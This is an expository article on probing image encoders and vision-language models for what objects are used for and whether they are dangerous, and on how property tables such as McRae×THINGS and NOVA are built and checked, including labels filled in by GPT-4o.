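# Probing image encoders for what objects are used for and whether they are dangerous

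## What it means to probe an image encoder for use and danger

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the picture's embedding. Programs that search photo collections or answer questions about an image work from embeddings rather than raw pixels. The numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell what one stands for by looking at it. To find out whether an embedding holds some fact about the object in the picture, researchers fit a small classifier to it, called a linear probe, and count how often the probe is right about objects that weren't used to fit it. They have probed for colours, shapes and materials, and also for what an object is for ("used for cutting") and whether it can hurt someone ("is dangerous").

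Take a photograph of a kitchen knife. A real embedding runs to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose the encoder gives only three: 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4. A probe for "used for cutting" consists of one weight for each number plus a constant. Let the weights be 2, 1 and −0.5, and the constant −1. The probe multiplies and adds:

$$2(0.9) + 1(-0.2) - 0.5(0.4) - 1 = 0.4$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns this sum $s$ into a probability, here about 0.60. Any probability above one half counts as a yes. A spoon with the embedding 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 gets a sum of −0.6 and a probability of about 0.35, which counts as a no. A probe for "is dangerous" would apply different weights to the same embeddings.

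To set the probe's weights, a researcher collects embeddings for many objects, labels each one yes or no, and runs a fitting procedure that adjusts the weights until the probe's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The encoder's weights stay fixed, so the probe can only use what the embedding already contains. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They attached probes at a series of depths in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into object classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of its answers wrong, and the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block.

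A probe can do better on a later layer because the information there is in a more usable form. The amount of information about the picture can't increase from one layer to the next. If a network computes $Y$ from the picture $X$, and then $Z$ from $Y$, information theory guarantees that $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the danger in time to escape. A probe's score measures how easily a weighted sum can pick out the property. A more powerful classifier might find more, but it might also simply memorise the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, reports that linear probes memorise less.

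### Images alone, class labels, captions

What an encoder makes convenient depends on how its builders trained it, and the encoders in this literature fall into three groups.

Some image encoders learn from images without any accompanying text. ViT-MAE learns by reconstructing the missing pixels in pictures that have patches hidden. DINOv2, built at Meta to produce general-purpose features (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), learns from 142 million unlabeled images using a student network and a teacher network. Neither training procedure provides the information that an object is a knife, or that knives and scissors are both used for cutting.

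Other encoders learn from class labels. MaxViT, for example, was trained to name the object class of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by class. These labels don't describe use or danger, but training on them makes the encoder represent photographs of the same kind of object more similarly.

CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, describes a training set of 400 million pairs. In the procedure that *Generative Models* (2026) describes, one encoder turns each image into a vector and a second encoder does the same for each text. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the procedure computes all $N \times N$ similarities between images and texts, then adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the mismatched pairs score low. SigLIP differs mainly in its loss function.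 Captions often mention what people are doing with an object, so these encoders could have learned to connect the look of a blade with the word "cut".

CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a researcher can obtain a direction for a property without any labelled images. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) describes how to do this for actions that objects make possible, by embedding the phrase for the action and its opposite and drawing a line between the two embeddings. A small set of labelled images then improves the fit.

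Swin-V2 was probably trained with labels, like MaxViT, although *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) lists it among the encoders that learn without them. That paper probed all of these encoders for the properties in McRae×THINGS, a table of 1,854 kinds of object and 278 properties. *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the network, notes in a comparison of its sizes that the "huge" one went through label-free training and the others through image classification. *SimMIM* (2021), which introduced that label-free method, does not list the large Swin-V2 among the Swin models the method was tried on. The Hugging Face download page for *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, the exact version named in the appendix of *Seeing What Tastes Good*, is tagged "Image Classification". None of these sources directly states how that file was trained,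 but all of them suggest that it was trained with labels. This matters because Oneata and colleagues take Swin-V2's high score as evidence that an encoder can learn object properties without labels. If Swin-V2 was trained with labels, the evidence for that claim has to come from DINOv2.

An image encoder cannot produce text on its own, so a vision-language model (VLM) joins one to a language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which the encoder extracts features, a smaller network called a projector translates them into the form that the language model takes as input, and the language model produces text. Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the models tested in that paper, combines a SigLIP2 encoder of about 300 million parameters with a language model of 1.7 billion. *A Survey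 on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) also counts CLIP as a VLM, of a "non-generative" kind, but in work on hazards and driving the term usually means a model that answers in text. Researchers can attach a probe at any stage of a VLM. Probing requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they study models with public weights, and the results do not automatically carry over to closed commercial systems.

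### Why use and danger are hard cases

A functional property is what people use an object for. It belongs to a concept, such as knives, so a single yes-or-no label covers the whole class. An affordance is an action that an object, or one part of it, makes possible. The two overlap considerably but differ in some cases. Prying the lid off a paint tin is an affordance of a sturdy knife, though nobody would give it as the purpose of knives. If the blade snaps off, that knife loses the affordance of cutting, but cutting is still a functional property of knives as a class.

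Affordances also have a location. A knife's blade cuts and its handle can be gripped, so a single answer for the whole knife doesn't show where to grasp it. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) still uses a linear probe on a frozen encoder, but the probe outputs a map over the image, so parts such as handles and rims can get their own answers. A high score on these maps is evidence that the encoder's features carry information about where an affordance is, which a high score on a whole-object label such as "used for cutting" doesn't show.

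Colour and shape are easier to probe for than use and danger because they are visible in the image, like the yellow of a banana. A picture of a knife on a table shows at most a thin bright edge as evidence that it cuts, and a steel ruler has a similar edge. Danger can be even less visible, since bleach without its label looks much like fabric softener.

Use and danger often follow from what the object is. If an encoder separates guns from everything else, a probe has nearly all the information it needs to mark guns as dangerous. Oneata and colleagues make this point about taste. Everything in their table that "tastes good" is food, and food is easy to recognise by eye, so a probe for taste may just be detecting food. It is debatable how much of a fault this is, since people also know that a hammer is for driving nails largely because they recognise a hammer. But knowledge that depends only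 on the category fails for unfamiliar objects and for members of a class that differ from the rest, such as a toy gun or a poisonous mushroom.

Then there is the situation, which matters for danger far more than for colour. Three sorts of danger need separate treatment.

A real firearm is a dangerous object whether it is photographed in a cabinet or in a hand, so one danger label for the concept "firearm" is enough, and each photograph doesn't need its own.

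A kitchen knife is dangerous in use but harmless in a drawer, and its sharp edge makes it both useful and dangerous. Whether people call it dangerous depends on how they interpret the question. Sommerauer and Fokkens titled their 2018 study of word embeddings *Firearms and tigers are dangerous, kitchen knives and zebras are not*, but a parent of a two-year-old might disagree about the knives. Oneata and colleagues mention the corkscrew as a similar case, where their probes classified it differently depending on the encoder and the right label is debatable.

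A pan whose handle sticks out over the edge of a stove is dangerous because of its position, even if neither the pan nor the stove counts as a dangerous object. Turning the handle inward removes most or all of the hazard without changing the objects in the picture. A label on the concept "pan" can't express this, so researchers need pictures that keep the objects the same and vary their positions. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, did this for building sites with 355 pairs of scenes that show the same worker and excavator, once close together and once well apart.

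### Three questions, and who asks them

Sometimes a probe cannot decode a property at all. Theodoridis and colleagues generated traffic scenes that differ in a single respect and fitted probes throughout several small VLMs. The presence of an object or a pedestrian was easy to decode from the middle of the image encoder onwards, but the direction an object faced had no clear linear encoding of its own in any of the models. They define "not encoded" as not linearly encoded, so the information may still be present in another form. A good score also needs careful interpretation, because a probe can use information from even an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

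A probe that scores well on "is dangerous" may be detecting features that often accompany danger rather than danger itself. For example, it could detect weapons and large predators but miss bleach and frayed electrical cable. If the objects held back for testing are also mostly weapons and predators, the score won't reveal the problem. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look for cases where danger and those features don't occur together, or measure how well those features alone predict danger.

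Belinkov calls the gap between probe and model a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after the model, for a different task. The probe's success shows that the model's internal state correlates with the property, but not whether the model uses the property to produce its output. Lin and colleagues therefore class probes as passive diagnostics and contrast them with interventions, in which a researcher changes the internal state and checks whether the output changes. Whether the model uses the property matters most for a VLM, which gives its own answer that a researcher can compare with the probe's. Zhou's two models encoded whether the worker was near the excavator, but still raised the alarm in most of the scenes where the worker was not near it.

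People who study concepts care mainly about decoding and correlates, not about whether any system acts on the information. Psychologists have long debated how much language and labels help people learn categories, and Oneata and colleagues treat the different kinds of encoder as stand-ins for the rival positions. If a probe can accurately predict "used for cutting" from an encoder trained without words, then images alone can supply much of what people know about cutting tools, provided the probe isn't relying on some correlated property instead.

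Anyone building a hazard monitor needs to know why it fails. Zhou lists three reasons why a monitor might wrongly report a worker in danger: the model failed to recognise the worker or the machine, it recognised both but did not encode the distance between them, or it encoded the distance but answered from a habitual association of workers and excavators with accidents. An encoder that recognises objects better would fix only the first failure. Training data with better spatial information might fix the second, but neither change would fix the third, which lies in the model's decision. The builder cannot tell from benchmark accuracy which repair is needed, because the false alarm looks the same in every case. Builders of household robots face the same choice of repairs, and a robot that misjudges a pan handle may also knock it.

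## Building the table of objects and properties

Before fitting a probe for "is dangerous", researchers have to decide which objects are dangerous. They record these decisions in a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property. Oneata and colleagues built one such table, McRae×THINGS. They took the concepts and pictures from the THINGS database and the properties from lists that psychologists had published twenty years earlier, and they used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to fill in the cells.

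### Choosing the concepts and the pictures

Many researchers pick their objects by hand, which risks an unrepresentative set. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), in *THINGS*, started instead from a list of about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5. They kept the 8,671 nouns rated 4 or higher, then cut the list to 3,397 by hand using about twenty rules.

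Two people matched each word to its senses in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and a third settled disagreements. This step separated different meanings of the same word, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports item, and merged synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa", leaving 3,228 concepts. Finally, Hebart and colleagues showed one picture of each concept to ten online workers and asked them to name the object. They dropped 1,374 concepts because too few workers gave the expected name. In 706 of these cases, workers used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay. The remaining 1,854 concepts are the rows of McRae×THINGS.

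The hand-made rules affect danger more than most properties. They exclude specific drugs and chemical compounds, as well as anything that people need to read text to identify. These exclusions make sense for a picture database, but they made household poisons such as bleach unlikely to be included. They did not keep out weapons, and "weapon" is one of the 27 broad categories that Hebart and colleagues derived by asking online workers what kind of thing each object is.

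The 26,107 photographs come from web searches, with at least 12 for each concept and about 14 on average, all cropped to a square. They show objects in natural surroundings because pictures cut out from their background may exaggerate the importance of shape. This is a drawback for probing, since the surroundings also affect the embedding. If most photographs of a kitchen knife also show a chopping board, a probe can use the board to predict the knife's properties.

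### Asking people what objects are like

The columns come from property norms. In a typical study, participants read a word such as "zebra" and type whatever properties come to mind. The best-known set is the McRae norms, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005. It covers 541 concepts and 2,524 distinct properties. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, which compares such studies, reports that the set had 725 participants, with 30 for each concept. "Used for transportation" appears in the lists for both "car" and "scooter".

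Raw answers need a lot of cleaning. McRae and colleagues split compound answers, so that "has four wheels" also counts as "has wheels", and they kept a property for a concept only if at least 5 of the 30 people had produced it. In *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) automated much of this work. Their 123 participants, all native speakers of British English, typed at least five properties per concept on a web page and chose a linking word such as "is", "has" or "made of" for each one. Software then removed words like "really" and "very" and converted plurals and inflected verbs to a common form, and the researchers went through the results by hand afterward.

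Deciding which answers mean the same thing takes judgement. Devereux and colleagues merged "made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric" because different people had typed them, which suggests that they meant the same property but chose different words. They also merged "is lethal" into "does kill". The result covers 638 concepts, and the published files include every property that at least two people produced, so users can set their own cutoff.

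In their entry for "turtle", 23 of the 30 participants wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims, and only one that it is not dangerous. That last answer falls below either cutoff, so the cleaned list doesn't include whether turtles are dangerous. The number of properties listed for a concept also varies between studies. Devereux and colleagues compared the 415 concepts that both sets of norms cover, using a cutoff of five for both. Their own participants produced about two more properties per concept, and the number of properties per concept correlated at only 0.35 between the two studies.

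The larger problem is that people leave out properties they know to be true. In the McRae norms, "has teeth" appears for "tiger" but not for "cat". Participants know that cats have teeth but don't think to write it down. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and little else, but when asked directly, most agree that it's also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

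A blank cell can mean that the property is false or that nobody thought of it. If the cell for whether cats have teeth is blank, a researcher who treats blanks as "no" will mark a probe wrong for predicting that they do. The gaps for danger probably follow a pattern, because people are likely to mention danger for a grenade or a tiger, where it's the most striking property, and to forget it for a ladder. The objects marked dangerous are then mostly weapons and predators.

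People also under-report whatever is hard to put into words. For a knife, it is easy to write "is sharp" but much harder to describe the grip and wrist movement that make it safe to use, even though anyone who cooks knows them.

### Rating every word on fixed scales

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the dimensions themselves and asking people to rate every word on each one. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) did this in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, using 65 dimensions that correspond to kinds of experience, such as brightness, pain and movement of the arms. They argue that the yes-or-no features in older theories can't serve as basic components of meaning because they are themselves complex concepts.

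*How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features* describes the procedure for the first 242 words. Online participants answered questions such as "To what degree do you think of a chair as having a fixed location?" on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). Each word got about 30 ratings. Participants could also answer "not applicable", which the researchers recorded as 0. A zero can therefore mean either that an object lacks the quality or that the question did not apply to it.

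The full set has 535 words, but Oneata and colleagues could match only 155 of them to THINGS. *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* breaks the set down into 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. Many of the nouns, such as "irony" and "gratitude", name things that can't be photographed. Participants rated the adjective "dangerous" on all 65 dimensions, but they didn't rate how dangerous any object is. The closest dimensions listed in *Demonstrative Reference and Semantic Space* are "Harm" and "Pain". Specific uses such as cutting have no dimension of their own, so these ratings are little help in probing for functional properties.

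### Filling all the cells of McRae×THINGS

Oneata and colleagues kept the properties that McRae's participants had produced and discarded the blanks. Of the 2,524 properties, they first dropped those that appear with fewer than five concepts. Then they merged near-duplicates such as "used by the military", "used by soldiers" and "used by the army". To find these, they used a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each phrase into a vector, and measured the cosine similarity between every two vectors $u$ and $v$:

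$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Oneata and colleagues merged phrases that scored above 0.9. A high threshold is sensible because phrases can look alike and still differ in a way that matters, such as "has 2 legs" and "has 4 legs". The 278 properties that remained after both steps fall into ten types, including functional, taxonomic and visual-colour. "Is dangerous" belongs to the encyclopaedic type, along with properties such as "grows on trees".

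Next came the cells. For each concept and each property, Oneata and colleagues sent GPT-4o a question of the form "Is X a common trait of Y, in the sense of Z?", where Z is a short definition from THINGS. The definition tells the model which kind of bat the question is about. The number of questions is

$$1{,}854 \times 278 = 515{,}412$$

and the bill came to $127.64, or about 40 questions for a cent. No earlier norming study could have afforded to ask people that many questions.

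Oneata and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to reply in a fixed format with a field for the answer, normally "true" or "false". Some answers came back as "TRUE" or "yes", some had an explanation inside the answer field, and some used the wrong kind of quotation mark. These problems had not appeared in smaller trials. The researchers wrote a short parsing program that reduced every reply to yes or no, and they admit that a more precise prompt might have prevented many of the irregularities.

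The number of concepts labeled "is dangerous" rose from 121 in the McRae norms to 299 in THINGS, but THINGS also has 3.4 times as many concepts. If danger were equally common in both sets, the count would have risen to about 415 without any change in how the labels were produced. The share of concepts labeled dangerous actually fell, from about 22% to 16%, while the share labeled "tastes good" rose from 5% (28 concepts) to 18% (335 concepts). Because the two collections contain different mixtures of objects, we can't tell from the totals how many missing labels GPT-4o filled in. To find out, we would need to compare the labels for concepts that appear in both.

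Filling the cells also does not add missing columns. McRae's participants mentioned all 278 properties spontaneously, for at least five concepts each. If few people thought to write "can trap fingers" or "gets hot when in use", those properties will be missing however many questions GPT-4o answers. Oneata and colleagues point out that the McRae norms are biased towards what is easy to say, and their table has the same bias. This is why they also ran their probes on the Binder ratings.

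### Other ways to use a language model

Several groups have used language models to build norms, and they differ mainly in whether the model lists properties or judges them.

In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, list the properties of the 1,854 object concepts in THINGS. Each prompt gave three example questions, such as "What are the properties of a chair?", with answers from the McRae norms, and then asked the same question about one THINGS concept. They repeated this 30 times per concept with different examples, to simulate 30 participants. After cleaning, GPT-3 had produced about 102 properties per concept, compared with 13 in the McRae norms and 36 in the CSLB norms. Many appeared only once or twice, and Hansen and Hebart removed the properties that came up in very few runs for a concept, which cut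 the number of distinct properties from 63,467 to 11,683.

To shorten long answers, the cleaning software deleted subordinate clauses, including those that begin with "when" or "if", so "it is dangerous when it is wet" would become "it is dangerous". This rule changed only 1.83% of all properties, but it deletes the words that distinguish an object that is dangerous in itself from one that is dangerous only in certain situations.

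The examples in the prompt also influence what the model lists. GPT-3 produced more functional properties than the CSLB participants, but it was closer to the McRae norms, which had supplied its examples. Hansen and Hebart acknowledge that the model may have been imitating those examples rather than listing every property it could. A model's list also still has gaps. GPT-3 was trained on what people write, so it may leave out the cat's teeth for the same reason people do.

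Another procedure adds a second stage, in which the model judges every pair of object and property. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used this procedure on a small scale. GPT-3 listed the features of each of 30 concepts five times, which gave 580 distinct features, and then answered whether each concept had each feature, a full grid of 17,400 questions.

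Suresh and colleagues had people list the properties and used machines only for the judging. They asked 50 online workers to list properties for 786 concepts, and collected about 25,000 different phrases. They merged phrases with nearly the same meaning, such as "is furry" and "feels furry", but deliberately kept "is hairy" and "is furry" separate. This left about 20,000 properties, from which they drew a random sample of about 8,200.

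That gave 6,436,554 pairs of concept and property, too many to send to GPT-4o at a reasonable price. The researchers therefore used a cheaper open model, Flan-T5 XXL, for a first pass over every pair that no participant had listed. If Flan-T5 answered "false", the cell stayed at 0. If it answered "true", they asked GPT-4o the same question and changed the cell to 1 only if GPT-4o also answered "true". They had chosen these two models by comparing several candidates with human judgements on a sample of concept-property pairs. This procedure can correct a wrong "true" from Flan-T5 but not a wrong "false", which nobody rechecks. That is a reasonable risk because Flan-T5 tended to say "true" too often.

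The finished table, which Suresh and colleagues call NOVA, has about 700 properties per concept, compared with about 20 in the human lists. It is unclear from the published figures how many pairs GPT-4o rejected in the second pass. Flan-T5 answered "true" for 534,010 pairs, or about 679 per concept. Adding the 20 that people had listed gives 699, so the final average should be well below 700 if GPT-4o had rejected many of those pairs. Either GPT-4o rejected very few, or 534,010 is the number left after the second pass.

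For functional properties there is also a route that involves no questions at all. Lam, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact with them*, searched about three billion words of web pages and Wikipedia for sentences in which someone does something to one of the THINGS objects. For each object $i$ and verb $k$ they calculated

$$P(i,k) = \max\left(\log\frac{p(i,k)}{p(i)\,p(k)},\ 0\right)$$

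where $p(i,k)$ is how often the verb applies to the object, and $p(i)$ and $p(k)$ are how often each occurs overall. The score is above zero when the two go together more often than chance would predict. Lam and colleagues then compressed the scores for 2,541 verbs into 70 groups, one of which contains "sharpen", "blunt", "wield", "plunge" and "thrust".

This comes closer to affordances than the norms do. Lam and colleagues note that a typical norm combines many affordances. For example, "is a vegetable" implies that people can plant the thing, cook it and slice it. But their method counts only the object that the verb acts on, such as the bread in "she cut the bread with a knife". It links a knife to "sharpen" and "wield" but not to "cut", so the scores show what people do to a knife and largely miss what they do with it.

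### What each choice favours

| Table | Concepts | Properties | What fills a cell | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae norms | 541 | 2,524 | At least 5 of 30 people listed the property | Number of people |
| CSLB norms | 638 | 5,929 | At least 2 of 30 people listed it | Number of people |
| Binder ratings | 535 words | 65 | People rated every word on every dimension | Average from 0 to 6 |
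| GPT-3 norms | 1,854 | 11,683 | GPT-3 listed it in more than a few of 30 runs | Number of runs |
| NOVA | 786 | about 8,200 | A person listed it, or two models agreed that it is true | Yes or no |
| McRae×THINGS | 1,854 | 278 | GPT-4o called it a common trait | Yes or no |

When people list an object's properties, they tend to name the ones that set it apart. Such lists are useful to a psychologist who wants to know what people think of first, but they are poorly suited to probing. A probe learns as much from "no" labels as from "yes" labels, and a property missing from a list may still be true of the object. Asking about every pair of object and property provides real "no" labels, but it requires trusting whoever answers half a million questions.

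The answer to a yes-or-no question about a borderline case depends on how the question is worded. Oneata and colleagues asked about a "common trait". Suresh and colleagues asked whether the property is "true", and they told the people whose judgements served as their benchmark to accept anything that is sometimes true. A kitchen knife is sometimes dangerous, so it should count as dangerous under that instruction, but under "common trait" the answer could be yes or no. A graded scale avoids the forced choice because participants can rate the knife in the middle. However, an average of 3 out of 6 is ambiguous, since it may mean that everyone finds knives moderately harmful or that half the participants answered 0 and the other half 6.

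All six tables assign values to words. GPT-4o labeled "knife" from the word and a definition, without the photographs, so its answer applies to every picture of a knife in THINGS, including any that show a blunt butter knife. To match these labels, Oneata and colleagues average the embeddings of all the pictures of a concept, which gives each probe one vector and one label per concept. Averaging suits properties of the whole class and reduces the effect of odd photographs, but it also removes any difference between a knife in a drawer and a knife in a toddler's hand. To keep that difference, a researcher would need someone to look at and label each of the 26,107 photographs, about 14 times the number of concepts.

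## Checking the property labels before training on them

Mislabelled objects shift a probe's weights towards the wrong answers during training and cause some of its right answers to be counted as errors during scoring. GPT-4o's 515,412 answers are too many to read in full, so researchers have to check them selectively.

The quickest check is to compare the labels with human lists and measure the share of listed properties that the model also found, which is its recall. Next, people judge a sample of the model's "yes" answers, and the share they accept is its precision. Several people should judge each item, because if they disagree there may be no right answer. A researcher can then reword the question and see how many answers change. The last and slowest check is to go through the borderline objects by hand. Oneata and colleagues report only recall for McRae×THINGS.

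### High recall, unknown precision

They chose ten properties, one of each type, and looked at the concepts for which McRae's participants had listed them. GPT-4o agreed with the participants in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the property, so it rarely misses what people find obvious. But this check measures only recall, and a program that answered "true" to every question would score 100%.

An invented example shows how much a good recall figure can hide. Suppose 250 of the 1,854 concepts are truly dangerous and the model finds 96% of them, which is 240. Suppose it also wrongly calls 3% of the other 1,604 dangerous, which is about 48. It has then labelled 288 concepts dangerous, and its precision is

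$$\frac{240}{240+48} \approx 0.83$$

One in six "dangerous" labels is wrong, even though both error rates seem small. Harmless concepts outnumber dangerous ones by more than six to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The proportion of wrong labels is higher for rarer properties. If a property had only 50 true cases, the same two error rates would make more than half of its positive labels wrong.

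The gaps in human lists also make the recall figure look better than it should, since it covers only the properties people thought to write down. The lists can't be used to measure precision either, because a correct label may be missing from them. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) gives an idea of how much is missing. BERT, an early language model, generated adjectives for a set of nouns, and two annotators judged whether each adjective described its noun. Among the top-ranked adjectives, both annotators accepted 39, but only 15 matched the human-made reference list. Among the top ten for each noun, both accepted 224, and 89 matched the list.

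Measuring precision therefore requires new human judgements. For danger, people could judge every positive label, because GPT-4o gave only 299. The 1,555 negative labels are harder to check. In the invented example, only 10 of 1,566 negatives are wrong, so a random sample of 300 would contain about two of them.

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, checked labels where mistakes were likely. They were extending the CSLB norms, in which "falcon" has the property "is a bird" but not "is an animal". They asked online workers about objects that their classifiers marked positive but the existing labels did not, and about words whose embeddings were close to those of known positive examples. This is a good way to find errors, but estimating the error rate of the whole table also requires a random sample.

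### What the rise from 121 to 299 shows

Oneata and colleagues also note that the number of positive concepts rose, as they had wanted, and give three examples. The shares below assume that the first count is out of all 541 McRae concepts.

| Property | McRae norms | Share of 541 | McRae×THINGS | Share of 1,854 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is dangerous | 121 | 22.4% | 299 | 16.1% |
| lays eggs | 39 | 7.2% | 83 | 4.5% |
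| tastes good | 28 | 5.2% | 335 | 18.1% |

Oneata and colleagues never state that assumption, though it is natural. They give the sizes of the two collections but don't say what the 121 is out of. If they counted only the McRae concepts that also occur in THINGS, the share for danger started above 22% and fell more steeply.

The fall isn't evidence that GPT-4o missed dangerous things, because the shares also depend on which objects are in the collection. The share for "lays eggs" fell even more in proportion, and GPT-4o is unlikely to have mislabeled birds, so egg-laying animals probably make up less of THINGS. The jump in "tastes good" may likewise partly reflect a larger proportion of food.

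The rise in the count from 121 to 299 also doesn't show that GPT-4o filled the gaps. If all 541 McRae concepts are in THINGS and GPT-4o kept all 121 dangerous ones, 178 positives are new. These could all be among the 420 McRae concepts that nobody had listed as dangerous, but they could also all be among the 1,313 concepts that McRae's participants never saw, in which case GPT-4o didn't fill a single gap.

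Oneata and colleagues had to match the shared concepts to compute recall, and they have published their table, so finding the filled gaps is mostly counting. Someone would then have to judge whether each one is a repaired omission or a false positive.

### How NOVA's labels fared against people

Suresh and colleagues did much more checking for NOVA, their table of 786 concepts. They paired concepts with properties at random, so that "alligator" might come with "has legs", "has wheels" or "has ears", and asked 556 online workers whether each property was true. Each worker judged about 110 pairs, and each of the 10,545 pairs got at least five judgements.

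The workers split on about 40% of the pairs. Suresh and colleagues set these aside, since either answer from a model would have matched somebody's, and used the 6,122 unanimous pairs as the truth. They scored each model with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of true pairs that the model accepts, $F$ is the share of false pairs it accepts, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. The procedure used for NOVA, in which GPT-4o rechecked every "true" from the cheaper model Flan-T5, had a $d'$ above 3.0.

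That is very good discrimination, but models with the same $d'$ can differ in precision. A model that accepts 93.3% of true pairs and 6.7% of false ones has a $d'$ of 3, as does a stricter model that accepts 84.1% and 2.3%. For the 250 invented dangerous concepts, the first would have a precision of about 69% and the second about 85%. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of NOVA's extra properties may be false positives.

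The score also comes only from pairs on which everyone agreed, and it pools all property types. It's hard to say how well it applies to a column like "is dangerous", where many of the interesting cases would probably have been in the discarded 40%.

Flan-T5 may also miss true properties. The earlier *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) tested the model on 295 animals and artefacts whose properties people had already verified. The model missed 20–30% of those properties and labelled as true many others that were not in the human data. In NOVA, a "false" from Flan-T5 was final, so any such miss stayed in the table. The high $d'$ suggests that these misses are rarer on clear-cut pairs.

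Suresh and colleagues also tested the table as a whole. They built 1,424 questions of the form "is an accordion more like a flute or a geyser?", using only cases where NOVA and the human lists implied opposite answers. For the accordion, NOVA favoured the flute and the human lists favoured the geyser. The majority of 31 students chose NOVA's answer on 86.2% of the questions, so the added properties clearly carry information about what objects have in common. But NOVA has about 700 properties per concept, and a wrong answer on danger would barely change an object's overall similarity to others, so this test doesn't show whether the labels for any single property are accurate.

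### When the raters disagree

For *From concepts to models* (2015), three native English speakers labelled all 7,257 concept-property pairs in the McRae norms "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all", as in "all tricycles have three wheels". The study measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between "no" and "all" more heavily than one between "most" and "all".

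Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, averaged 0.57 for taxonomic properties such as "an axe is a tool". It was 0.40 for functional properties and 0.37 for encyclopaedic ones, which include "is dangerous". Even careful raters therefore agreed only moderately on the two kinds of property at issue here, although other people had already volunteered the pairs they were rating. One of the three raters used "all" for over 70% of the pairs, partly because people use the word differently.

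In *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020) collected almost 200,000 judgements from 1,068 online workers, with about ten workers per item. The workers agreed or disagreed with sentences about a property and a concept, such as a claim that a wine glass can be made of plastic but rarely is. Agreement between workers was only 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for large groups of raters. It rose to 0.37 when the researchers merged their ten kinds of sentence into three broad answers: the property holds for most or all instances, for some, or for few or none.

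Carelessness alone does not seem to explain the workers' disagreement. When the three researchers did the task themselves on 154 items, they reached a kappa of only 0.51. Discussion raised it to 0.72, but they still could not agree on 23 items. Some properties have more than one reasonable answer. For example, some people see a leopard as yellow and others as brown.

To separate honest disagreement from carelessness, Sommerauer and colleagues looked for workers who contradicted themselves, for example by saying that flying is typical of penguins and also that penguins can't fly. They removed the answers of workers who did this too often and took a majority vote among the rest. Measured against the experts' labels, the filter raised the vote's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from about 0.8 to 0.88. Agreement among the remaining workers was still low. A researcher who relabels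 THINGS for danger could therefore get usable labels from people who often disagree, as long as each is consistent.

Wording also matters. After Sommerauer and colleagues improved their sentences, alpha rose from a little over 0.2 to 0.36, though by then they were also selecting better workers and had added new properties. Language models can be sensitive to the prompt too, as Suresh and colleagues found when they tested each model on a question alone and on the same question after two worked examples. GPT-4o beat every open model when it had the examples, but without them it did worse than Flan-T5 did with them.

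Oneata and colleagues used a single prompt wording for McRae×THINGS. Asking GPT-4o about all 1,854 concepts again with "Can X injure someone in normal use?" would cost about 46 cents at the price they paid. The concepts whose answers changed would be good ones for human raters to check.

### Is a corkscrew dangerous?

GPT-4o labels corkscrews as not dangerous. A corkscrew's tip can pierce a finger, but most corkscrews never hurt anyone, so it's debatable whether being dangerous is a "common trait" of corkscrews.

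The phrase has at least two readings. If a common trait is something that most instances actually show, hardly any household object would qualify. If it's something that most instances are capable of, nearly everything with a point or an edge would. The raters in *From concepts to models* ran into the same ambiguity with "missile explodes", to which one answered "some", one "most" and one "all". The first was probably thinking of missiles that actually go off, and the others of what missiles can do.

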